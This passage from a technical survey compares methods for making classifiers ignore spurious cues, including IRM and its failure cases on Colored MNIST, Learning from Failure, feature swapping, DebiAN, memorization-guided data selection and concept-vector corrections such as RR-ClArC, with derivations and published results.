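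The comparison covers ERM, exact IRM and the linear form of IRM, which requires only that no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in any training environment. IRMv1 approaches this linear form as its penalty weight λ grows.

With the original dataset's settings (α = 0.25, and β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training sets), exact IRM outputs 0.5 times the shape bit. The linear form of IRM finds the same solution. When β rises to 0.9 at test, this solution's loss stays at 0.375, while ERM's reaches 0.985.

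Kamath and colleagues then set α to 0.1 and β to 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Shape now predicts the label better than colour in both environments, so the problem should be easier. The outputs in the table are positive when the model agrees with the shape bit.

| Model | Output when shape and colour agree | Output when they disagree | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
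|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear form relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is more than twice that of exact IRM. (ERM's outputs give a test loss of about 0.30, not the published 0.28, but the order stays the same.) All three trained models are right 90 percent of the time in every environment, because each always predicts the label that the shape bit indicates. The linear form's high test loss comes from its high confidence on the wrong images.

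This is because its errors in confidence cancel. When shape and colour agree, its output is 0.956, but at β = 0.2 the correct average is 0.946. When they disagree, its output is 0.294 and the correct average is 0.385. The first output is slightly too high on 74 percent of the data, and the second is much too low on the other 26 percent. Scaling both outputs up or down would reduce one error but increase the other. At a multiplier of 1 these effects balance, so the derivative is zero. The same happens at β = 0.25, where the correct averages are 0.929 and 0.5. Exact IRM would reject this model because the correct average for the same output differs between environments.

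A short calculation that Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied to Kamath and colleagues shows when such solutions exist. Write the model as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The derivative is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

This has to hold for both training values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by the difference in b leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂, which has two kinds of solution:

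- If w₂ = 0, the model ignores colour, and w₁ is either 0 or a. The second value is the solution of exact IRM.
- If w₂ is not 0, then w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)), so the model uses colour.

The square root is real and positive only if a² > 1/2. If the shape bit is right more often than wrong, this means α must be below about 0.146. The original dataset, with α = 0.25, is well outside this range. At α = 0.1, the formula gives w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.331, which are the weights of the linear form in the table. Logistic loss has the same problem when α is below about 0.077.

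Adding more environments would not remove these solutions, because b no longer appears in the formula for either weight. The linear form still gives the colour-dependent model however many training environments are used, as long as each has β below 0.28. Raising λ also increases the reliance on colour in this example, moving the solution smoothly from ERM's level to the higher level of the linear form.

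The failure is less pronounced in networks trained on real digits. At the second setting, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 had lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss. The failure was clearer in a network that processes shape and colour in separate branches, especially when they made colour the stable feature instead of shape.

Requiring exact invariance also causes problems when data is limited, because the share of flipped labels in a sample is never exactly equal across environments. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing three noise levels for shape from 0.25 each to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small changes for colour. The linear form then output 0 for every image. IRMv1 still worked at moderate λ but gave the same useless output when λ was too large.

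*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, a counterpart to IRM, and tests both on two versions of Colored MNIST using two optimisation schemes, PM and ALM. The test losses are below, alongside those of an oracle.

| Method | Version a | Version b |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| ERM | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 (PM) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1 (ALM) | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI (PM) | 0.66 | 0.40 |
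| MRI (ALM) | 0.64 | 0.29 |

A model that gives both labels equal probability on every image has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. IRMv1 with PM also had this loss in training, so it apparently learned nothing from either shape or colour. The oracle's loss on version b would be consistent with label noise of about 5 or 6 percent, which is within the range where the linear form of IRM has extra solutions under logistic loss. MRI improves most over IRMv1 on version b.

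### How much the environments must differ

If colour had the same link to the label in both training sets, no method could identify the unstable feature from them. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured how large the difference has to be. They kept the average colour noise at 0.2 and varied the gap between the two training sets, for instance using 0.175 and 0.225. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever there was a gap, and it scored above 50 percent once the gap reached 0.05. Its accuracy kept rising as the gap widened and came close to the 70.6 percent of their greyscale model.

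How hard the problem is depends on the strength of the colour cue as well as the gap between the environments. With colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2, λ had to exceed about 19 before shape beat the colour-only compromise. With colour noise of 0.01 and 0.02, the same calculation gives about 1,100. One environment still has twice as many exceptions as the other, but in sets of 25,000 images that is 500 against 250, and relying on colour now reduces the loss much more.

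Choe and colleagues also made shape unstable by giving the two training sets different amounts of label noise, averaging 0.25. The colour noise stayed at 0.1 and 0.2. With a label-noise gap of 0.05, IRMv1 reached 70.4 percent test accuracy, compared with 66.2 percent without a gap. At a gap of 0.1, where shape and colour were equally unstable, its accuracy fell to about 50 percent. At larger gaps, IRMv1 gradually approached ERM, which classifies by colour.

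IRM therefore keeps whichever feature varies less, which may not be the core feature. If photographers in every country photographed cows on grass at the same rate, grass would be a stable feature and IRM would not penalize its use.

Choe and colleagues applied the same approach to film reviews, replacing colour with a full stop or an exclamation mark at the end of a sentence. When the link between punctuation and sentiment was reversed in the test data, ERM had an accuracy of 30.4 percent and IRMv1 61.4 percent. A model trained without the planted cue, but with the same label noise, reached 61.5 percent. However, the experiment used only one planted cue, with known probabilities, and a simple model that averages word vectors.

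IRM may need many more environments when there are several spurious cues. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse data in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have a relationship that changes between environments. All features follow normal distributions, and the image combines them. If it combines them linearly, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the unstable features if and only if there are more training environments than unstable feature dimensions.

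Suppose, for example, that two cues average 1 and 3 for label +1 in the first training set, and 3 and 1 in the second. For label −1 the averages have the opposite sign, and the noise is the same throughout. Each cue alone is unstable, but for label +1 their sum averages 4 in both sets, so IRM would treat the sum as a stable feature. A third training set with averages of 1 and 1 would reveal that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a combination like this always exists when there are too few environments and the cues change in sufficiently different ways. Adding the combination to the stable features also lowers the training loss, so IRM uses both instead of the stable features alone.

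By this count, one colour cue requires two environments, the number in the original dataset. Biased MNIST, with its seven planted cues, would require at least eight, even if each cue took up only one dimension. The count is specific to their model. In the two-bit example, the linear form fails with one cue, however many environments there are.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a result for nonlinear mixtures by constructing a network that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data and every feature elsewhere. When the unstable features have many dimensions, its IRMv1 penalty is extremely small because almost every training input falls in the first region. On a test environment far from the training sets, the network behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and if the cues also reverse strongly enough, its accuracy there is close to zero. The proof shows that such a network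 exists and is almost optimal under the IRMv1 objective, but not that ordinary training would find it.

Kamath and colleagues observe that this construction needs training environments that look different from the test environment. They cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Colored MNIST fully meets this condition, because red and green versions of every digit occur in all three environments and only their proportions change. Photographs of cows from Ireland and India would also overlap if both sets included some cows on grass and some in city streets. If every Irish cow stood on grass and every Indian cow in a street, a network could learn a separate rule for each background, and neither rule would necessarily work for cows on a beach.

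Even with overlap and stable relationships, IRM can fail in a new environment. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that each have a stable link to the label, so exact IRM can use either but not both. One feature is sometimes blank. If it is rarely blank in the training environments, IRM selects it because it gives a lower training loss. In a new environment where that feature is almost always blank, the model is hardly better than one that always outputs 0.

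### Choosing a model without seeing the test colours

The tuning set matters more for IRM than for most methods, because IRM is meant to do well in an environment unlike those available for tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this with DomainBed, a shared test program for methods that train on several environments. Both researchers had also worked on IRM. The first release covered nine methods and seven image datasets, including the two-class Colored MNIST. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and repeated the whole procedure three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

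They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training environments:** set aside some images from each training environment and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Left-out environment:** train with one training environment left out, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each of the others. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the best average.
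- **Test environment:** choose by accuracy on images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, but they use it to see how much better selection could help.

| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Left-out environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
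| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the original 17.1 and 66.9 percent, because DomainBed uses each of the three environments as the test set in turn and averages the results. When the reversed environment is the test set, a colour rule scores 10 percent. When it is one of the two training sets, it nearly cancels the colour cue in the other, so even ERM should learn shape and approach 75 percent. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53.3 percent, close to what both methods scored under the first rule. IRM therefore probably did not help in the one case where colour was misleading.

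The first rule is almost bound to favour colour, because on images from the original training sets a colour classifier gets 85 percent right and a perfect shape classifier gets only 75 percent. The second rule leaves too few environments for training. There are three in total, so reserving one for testing and leaving out another means training on only one. IRM's penalty cannot separate shape from colour without a second environment for comparison.

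IRM has a clear advantage only when models are selected on the test environment, where it beats ERM by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST. That gap accounts for IRM's small lead across all seven datasets under this rule, since ERM averages 70.7 percent on the other six and IRM 69.0. No method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than about one point under any of the three selection rules.

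However, the results on the other six datasets are weak evidence about spurious cues. One of the six consists of rotated digits, and the rest include photographs, drawings and wildlife pictures from different sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all six, changing the environment alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. In Colored MNIST, the same red 3 is likely to have one label in training and the other at test. IRM was designed for this kind of change in the relationship between images and labels, and ordinary photo collections rarely come with a record of which kind of change they contain.

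## Using a deliberately biased model to find the exceptions

The Learning from Failure (LfF) method of Nam and colleagues needs only the images and their labels, whereas IRM also needs to know which environment each image came from. LfF assumes that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the core feature. It trains two networks side by side. The first learns to rely on the cue as heavily as possible, and the second trains mainly on the images that the first gets wrong. If the first network has learned only colour, these are the bias-conflicting images, such as green 3s.

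The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups LfF with ReBias because both train the final model to differ from a deliberately biased one. ReBias needs a purpose-built network for the biased model, while LfF uses the loss function to bias its first network.

### The loss and the weights

The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The biased network in LfF uses generalized cross-entropy:

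(1 − p^q) / q.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so images that the network already predicts well count for relatively more. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. If the network gives an image's labeled class a probability of 0.9, the image keeps about 0.93 of its cross-entropy gradient. At a probability of 0.1, it keeps about 0.20.

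Cross-entropy by itself has the opposite effect. It gives more weight to examples where the network assigns the correct label a low probability p, because the gradient on that label's logit has size 1 − p. The table shows the two effects combined.

| Probability of the correct label | Share of gradient kept | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Gradient size, generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
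| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.308 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.039 |

An image whose correct class is predicted with probability 0.01 has about ten times the gradient of one predicted at 0.9 under cross-entropy, but less than half the gradient under the generalized loss. With ten digits, every image starts near 0.1. The network soon learns to use colour, which raises the probability for the bias-aligned images and lowers it for the exceptions. From then on the exceptions hardly affect training, so training does little to make the network learn shape.

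The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by the weight

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network on that image. For example, suppose the debiased network gives every image's correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives a red 3 a probability of 0.95, its weight is 0.07. If it gives a green 3 a probability of 0.01, the weight is 0.87. In a training set with 1 percent exceptions, they would then hold about 11 percent of the total weight. To keep training stable, Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each image's losses.

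The generalized loss was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy on digits with 1 percent exceptions, LfF reached 49.90 percent unbiased accuracy, no better than ERM and 24 points below the full method. A network trained this way learns some shape as well as colour, so its mistakes no longer identify the exceptions. The weighting also mattered, since accuracy was only 52.41 percent when they instead used the biased network to mask the second network's predictions, a technique from visual question answering.

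LfF's unbiased accuracy was even 0.9 to 4.2 points higher across the four levels of bias than that of group DRO, which uses the colour labels but optimises for the worst group.

### Corrupted CIFAR-10 and photographs of actions

In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the kind of image corruption usually indicates the class. This tests the same idea with a cue that is harder to describe than colour. The dataset has ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Nam and colleagues made two versions, one with effects such as snow, fog, contrast and pixelation, and the other with mostly noise and blur. On the first version, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 45.24 to 59.95 percent with 5 percent exceptions, and from 17.93 to 31.66 percent with 0.5 percent. The gains are similar in size to those on digits, but the final accuracy is much lower.

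Learning from Failure (LfF) also introduced Biased Action Recognition, a dataset of 2,595 photographs of six actions. The training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show it elsewhere. LfF's test accuracy was 62.98 percent, compared with 51.85 percent for ERM and 59.74 percent for ReBias. The backgrounds were already in the photographs, but the researchers sorted the images by place, so the training set still has one dominant cue.

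### Swapping the cue between images

LfF gives the exceptions more weight but can't add new ones. Lee and colleagues argue that this limits the method, because a network can memorise a few hundred exceptions without learning the full range of shapes. They found that varied exceptions helped more than repeated ones on digits and also on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 36.66 percent with variety and 33.08 percent with repetition. Combining the two worked best, giving 46.99 percent on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 83.77 percent on digits.

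The bias-aligned images already contain this variety. Among 60,000 digits with 1 percent exceptions, 59,400 show the usual colours but every style of handwriting. Lee and colleagues therefore combine the shape from one image with the colour from another, inside the representation:

1. Two encoders turn each image into a core vector and a cue vector. Two classifiers receive both vectors joined together.
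2. The cue classifier trains with generalized cross-entropy and the core classifier with the weighted loss from LfF. Each classifier's gradient reaches only its own encoder, which pushes colour into one vector and shape into the other.
3. After 10,000 training steps, the method shuffles the cue vectors within each batch. The shape of a red 3 may now appear with the colour of a green 8.
4. The core classifier must still answer 3, and the cue classifier must answer 8, the label of the image that supplied the colour.

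In symbols, if z is the original pair of vectors, z′ the shuffled pair, y the image's label and y′ the label that belongs to the borrowed cue, the loss is

W·CE(core(z), y) + λ₁·GCE(cue(z), y) + λ₂·[W·CE(core(z′), y) + λ₂·GCE(cue(z′), y′)].

CE is cross-entropy, GCE is generalized cross-entropy, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The delay in step 3 matters because both vectors still mix shape and colour early in training. When 1 percent of the training digits were exceptions, the two encoders reached 74.03 percent accuracy without swapping, 72.29 percent with swapping from the start, and 81.73 percent with delayed swapping.

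Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ), drawn from a collection of face photographs. The classifier must distinguish young people, aged 10 to 29, from old people, aged 40 to 59. Gender is the cue, because 99.5 percent of the training images show young women or old men. The table shows results from their experiments, measured by unbiased accuracy for the first two datasets and by accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ.

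| Dataset | Bias-conflicting images | ERM | ReBias | LfF | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19% | 70.47% | 52.50% | 65.22% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.09% | 87.40% | 61.89% | 81.73% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.86% | 92.91% | 71.03% | 84.79% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17% | 96.96% | 80.57% | 89.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08% | 22.27% | 28.57% | 29.95% |
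| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82% | 25.72% | 33.07% | 36.49% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.06% | 31.66% | 39.91% | 41.78% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42% | 43.43% | 50.27% | 51.13% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87% | 59.46% | 62.20% | 63.87% |

ReBias is best on coloured digits, the cue its small network was built for, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it barely improves on ERM until exceptions reach 5 percent. LfF and feature swapping help on all three datasets, with the one exception of LfF on digits at 5 percent. Swapping adds 9 to 20 points to LfF on digits but at most 3.4 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on faces. (A separate table of the method's components lists 52.31 percent for the full method on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1 percent, where the main comparison has 36.49. The lower figure fits better with the rest of the results.)

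The gain on faces may be small because the encoders did not separate age from gender. On digits, the cue classifier identified the colour correctly 98.07 percent of the time, and the core classifier lost less than five points when it received another image's cue vector. On BFFHQ, the cue classifier identified the person's gender correctly only 49.00 percent of the time, which is about chance, so shuffling its vectors between faces would do little to break the link between gender and age.

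### The attempt to reproduce the scores

Lee and colleagues measured lower LfF scores on coloured digits than the original paper reported. In 2022, Li and colleagues ran the officially released code to compare LfF with their own method, DebiAN, and could not reproduce the published Colored MNIST results either. Other users had reported the same problem. In Li and colleagues' runs, LfF did well on bias-conflicting images but was much less accurate on bias-aligned ones, so its unbiased accuracy was low. The same happened when they coloured the background instead of the digit.

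The original paper reports more balanced results. With 1 percent exceptions, its averages imply about 72 percent accuracy on bias-aligned images, close to the 74 percent on bias-conflicting ones. But even in these published results, the method misclassifies more than a quarter of the aligned images, while ERM gets nearly all of them right.

Li and colleagues conclude that LfF concentrates too much on the exceptions. The weight formula supports this, because an image's weighted loss, L_B × L_D / (L_B + L_D), can never exceed L_B. Once the biased network classifies red 3s correctly with high confidence, their weighted loss stays near zero however badly the debiased network classifies them. Training would then do little to correct a debiased network that had learned to treat red as evidence against a 3. This kind of overcorrection also seems to affect REPAIR.

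The reported results for LfF do agree on Corrupted CIFAR-10. When Lee and colleagues ran LfF on the same two sets of corruptions as the original paper, all eight scores came within 2.3 points of the published ones. So there is good evidence that LfF improves on ERM there, but the size of its advantage on coloured digits remains in doubt.

### When the easiest feature is not the whole problem

LfF works if the biased network learns the cue before the core feature and learns nothing else. Its mistakes then coincide with the exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the cue to come first in a simplified model with two classes, one cue and a very wide network that processes cue and core feature separately. If a is the share of bias-aligned images, and s and c are the strengths of the cue and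 the core feature, the network initially learns the cue faster when

s(2a − 1) > c.

If the cue is strong enough relative to the core feature, then for a period early in training the expected loss is below ln 2 on every aligned image and above ln 2 on every conflicting one, so the loss alone separates them. The cue needs to be only about 1.02 times as strong as the core feature at 99 percent alignment, but 2.5 times as strong at 70 percent, so methods of this kind depend on how common the bias is. The result covers only this early period, and a real network, unlike the model analyzed here, shares its weights between features.

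The assumption also fails when there is a second cue. On Multi-Color MNIST, where the left background colour is a stronger cue than the right one, Li and colleagues found that the biased network in LfF identified exceptions to the left colour almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on exceptions to the right colour. This affected the final classifier's accuracy.

| Colours that agree with the digit | ERM | LfF | DebiAN |
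|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| Right only | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Mean | 57.4% | 52.0% | 72.0% |

LfF shifted the classifier's reliance from one spurious cue to the other. In most images where the left colour doesn't match the digit, the right colour still does, so giving these images more weight rewards a classifier that uses the right colour. When both colours matched the digit in 95 percent of images, the random seed determined which colour the biased network learned. Yet Li and colleagues note that LfF had performed best on Biased MNIST, whose seven cues are equally common.

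DebiAN looks for the classifier's errors while the classifier trains, whereas LfF's biased network trains without any information about the classifier. For each class, a network called the discoverer splits the images into two groups. Its loss is −ln|P₁ − P₂|, where P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct label in each group, so it searches for the split with the largest gap. A penalty on lopsided splits stops it from putting every image in one group. The classifier then trains with more weight on the group where it does worse, and the two networks take turns training. If the classifier stops using the left colour and starts using the right one, the discoverer can find the new gap. The weights range from 1 to 2, so no image drops out of training. DebiAN still gets only 16 percent right when neither colour helps, and on digits with a single colour its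 unbiased accuracy is about the same as the other methods' or slightly lower.

The assumption can also fail because images can be difficult for other reasons. An unusual bedroom or a blurred photograph may have a high loss without contradicting any cue. Li and colleagues trained scene classifiers on ten classes from one photograph collection, Places, and tested them on another, LSUN. Neither collection had a deliberately added cue. ERM scored 79.3 percent, DebiAN 80.0 percent and LfF 71.1 percent, so LfF did worse than training without debiasing.

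Wrong labels would cause similar trouble. Researchers originally proposed generalized cross-entropy to keep networks from fitting wrong labels, and LfF uses the same property to keep its biased network from fitting the exceptions. Its second network then concentrates on the images the first one did not fit. A set of 60,000 digits with 0.5 percent exceptions contains 300 of them. If one label in a hundred were wrong, the set would also contain about 600 mislabelled images, and most of those would get a high weight too.

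### Selecting a small training set

By 2025, some researchers were trying to choose better training images and then train with ordinary ERM. Fazla and Hashemi describe a 2025 result by Mulchandani and Kim, in which removing a small share of the images that had both the cue and a hard core feature clearly improved worst-group accuracy. That experiment used bias labels. Without them, the usual difficulty scores are misleading because they depend mostly on the cue. For example, a common-looking bird on an unusual background can score as harder than a rare-looking bird on the usual one.

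Fazla and Hashemi's method gives each image separate difficulty scores for the cue and the core feature, without bias labels. It again starts with a deliberately biased network. After each pass through the data, it weights each image by exp(−loss / median loss), so an image with a loss near zero gets a weight near 1, while an image with five times the median loss gets 0.007.

They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding its outputs to the logarithms of the biased network's probabilities before computing the loss. If the biased network gives the correct label for a red 3 a probability of 0.95, the combined prediction is already good and the second network has little to learn from that image. If it gives the correct label for a green 3 a probability of 0.01, the second network has to supply nearly all the evidence for a 3. Earlier methods used the second network as the final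 classifier, but here it only provides scores.

An image's cue score is its average loss over the training of the biased network, and its core score is its average loss over the training of the second. Average loss is a cheap substitute for a memorization score, which measures how much a model's success on an image depends on having trained on that very image. Selection then proceeds as follows:

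1. Cluster the images into two groups by their losses under the biased network. The group with high losses should contain most of the exceptions.
2. Pick images at random from that group until it runs out or the new training set is full.
3. Fill any remaining places from the other group. For a large training set, take the images with the lowest core scores. For a small one, sample evenly across the range of core scores to preserve variety.
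4. Train a new classifier by ERM on the selected images, with the classes balanced.

In their version of Colored MNIST, 0.5 percent of the images are exceptions. A training set one tenth of the original size can include all of them, but they would still make up only 5 percent of it. The results below compare different ways of choosing that tenth.

| Training images | Bias labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
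|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Random tenth | No | 1.8% | 24.8% |
| Hardest tenth by EL2N, a standard difficulty score | No | 52.7% | 76.6% |
| Random tenth, balanced by group | Yes | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Memorization-guided tenth | No | 83.4% | 91.8% |

The random tenth shows that a smaller training set does not help by itself. The group-balanced tenth did worse than the memorization-guided one, but its spread over three runs was almost 14 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The guided selection also raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2 to 79.4 percent on MetaShift, a benchmark of photographs in different contexts, although average accuracy fell from 87.3 to 85.0 percent. On UrbanCars-B, a set of car images, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0 to 84.3 percent.

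The comparison with older debiasing methods on Colored MNIST is less reliable, because Fazla and Hashemi copied most of those scores from other papers. They list LfF at 77.0 percent in the worst group, but it scored 0.0 percent in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which also used 0.5 percent exceptions. The ERM baselines also differ widely, at 56.6 percent with balanced classes and 0.0 percent without. LfF needs no bias labels for training, but Fazla and Hashemi mark it as using them in its tuning set, so the score they quote may depend on them.

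## Correcting a trained model along a concept direction

The methods so far change how a network trains. One can also correct a trained network that already relies on a spurious cue, by finding the direction in its representation that stands for the cue and correcting the network along that direction. For coloured digits, moving a representation along the colour direction should affect the later layers in the same way as recolouring the digit. These corrections can take little compute because they leave most of the network unchanged.

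### Estimating the direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of such a direction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how strongly a trained network relies on a concept such as stripes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

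Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compare such regression-based CAVs with a simpler estimate, the signal CAV:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄).

Here a(x) is the representation of image x, t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, and the bars denote averages. Because t has only two values, h points from the average representation of images without the concept to the average representation of images with it.

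The two estimates can differ because the direction that best separates two groups is not always the direction from one group to the other. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, t + n and n, where t encodes colour and n is variation unrelated to colour, such as stroke thickness. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel n, so its CAV points along (1, −1). But recolouring a digit changes only the first number, so the true colour direction is (1, 0). The signal CAV recovers this direction, while the regression-based CAV is 45 degrees off.

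To measure this in real networks, Dreyer and colleagues inserted artefacts into images and recorded how the representation changed. In VGG-16, a convolutional network, the cosine between the signal CAV and the average change was above 0.9. For CAVs from four kinds of regression, including support vector machines, it was below 0.6. Heatmaps of where each CAV responds in an image did not clearly differ between CAVs for the inserted artefacts, so visual inspection would have missed the problem.

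Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the images used to estimate a CAV should usually come from a single class. Otherwise the CAV, like a colour probe, can also pick up differences in shape. Using a single class requires bias-conflicting images, such as green 3s.

### Projecting the cue out

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each representation a with

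h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where v is the CAV scaled to length 1 and z is the average representation of images without the artefact. The product vᵀ(a − z) is the image's distance from that average along the CAV. Subtracting it gives every image the same position along v. On Colored MNIST, where no digit is without colour, z could be the average for one chosen colour.

A two-dimensional example shows what this can cost. Let colour point along (1, 0) and shape along (cos θ, sin θ), so that θ is the angle between them. An image with shape strength α and colour strength β then has the representation

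(α cos θ + β, α sin θ).

Projecting out colour makes the first number the same for every image and leaves only α sin θ to indicate the shape. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the whole shape signal remains. If they are not, they are called entangled, and part of the shape signal is lost. At 60 degrees apart, 0.87 of its length remains, and at 20 degrees, 0.34 remains.

The final layer could amplify the weaker signal, but it would also amplify any noise. Suppose 3s have a shape strength of 1 and 8s of −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. After the projection, the best possible classifier gets 97.7 percent right if the directions are perpendicular, 95.8 percent at 60 degrees and 75.3 percent at 20 degrees. A final layer trained before the projection may do even worse unless it is retrained.

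Projecting out an inaccurate CAV leaves some of the colour signal behind. If the cosine between the CAV and the true colour direction is r, the fraction of the signal's length that remains is √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 for a cosine of 0.9 and 0.80 for a cosine of 0.6. By this calculation, the regression-based CAVs in VGG-16 would have removed less than a fifth of the average signal's length.

Even when the average colour difference is estimated perfectly, projecting it out can leave colour information that a nonlinear layer can use. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every green digit, and either 1 or −1 with equal probability for every red one. Its average is 0 for both colours, so the signal CAV has no component along it and the projection leaves it unchanged. A linear rule using this number can separate at most half of the red digits from the green ones, but a later layer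 that ignores its sign can separate all of them.

### Penalising the response to the cue

Dreyer and colleagues' own method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), keeps the representation and retrains the layers after it. If f̃ stands for these later layers, the loss is

L = CE + λ (∇ₐ[m · f̃(a(x))] · h)²,

where CE is the usual cross-entropy, λ is the strength of the penalty and m contains one weight per class. The gradient ∇ₐ measures how the weighted class scores respond to small changes in the representation. Its product with h measures the response to the cue alone. The layers that produce the representation stay frozen, since h would otherwise no longer point along the cue.

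If all the weights in m were 1, a colour that raised the score for 3 as much as it lowered the score for 8 would incur no penalty, because the two effects would cancel. Dreyer and colleagues get better results by randomly setting each weight to −1 or 1 for every image. Averaged over these random signs, the penalty is the sum of the squared responses of the individual classes, so opposite effects on different classes no longer cancel.

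Entanglement also limits the penalty. For a single linear layer with weight vector w, the penalty is λ(w · h)², which is zero only when w is perpendicular to the colour direction h. A weight vector of length 1 that meets this condition can respond to shape with strength at most sin θ, the same limit as for the projection. A moderate λ allows a compromise in which the network keeps some of its response to colour.

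Dreyer and colleagues ran experiments on four datasets. In three of them, they added an artefact to training images of only one class. They brightened hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion photographs from the ISIC collection, and added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs. The fourth dataset, CelebA, already contained a spurious cue for the task of recognising blonde hair, because people wearing collars are rarely blonde in its photographs. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy in percent on clean test images and on images with the artefact, after ten epochs of fine-tuning. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) is an older method that penalises the network for responding to marked areas of the image.

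| Method | Bone age, clean / artefact | ISIC, clean / artefact | ImageNet, clean / artefact | CelebA, clean / artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| RRR | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

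RRR needs a cue with a specific location in the image, such as a timestamp or a collar, so it did not help with brightness, which affects the whole image. RR-ClArC had the best or tied-best accuracy on images with the artefact for all four datasets and all three network architectures that Dreyer and colleagues tested. It lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 points, with the largest drop for EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC. P-ClArC was much less predictable, and reduced that same network's clean accuracy from 84.2 to 19.7 percent.

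The choice of CAV also affected the correction. With VGG-16 and the three inserted artefacts, RR-ClArC did best with signal CAVs, as expected from their closer alignment.

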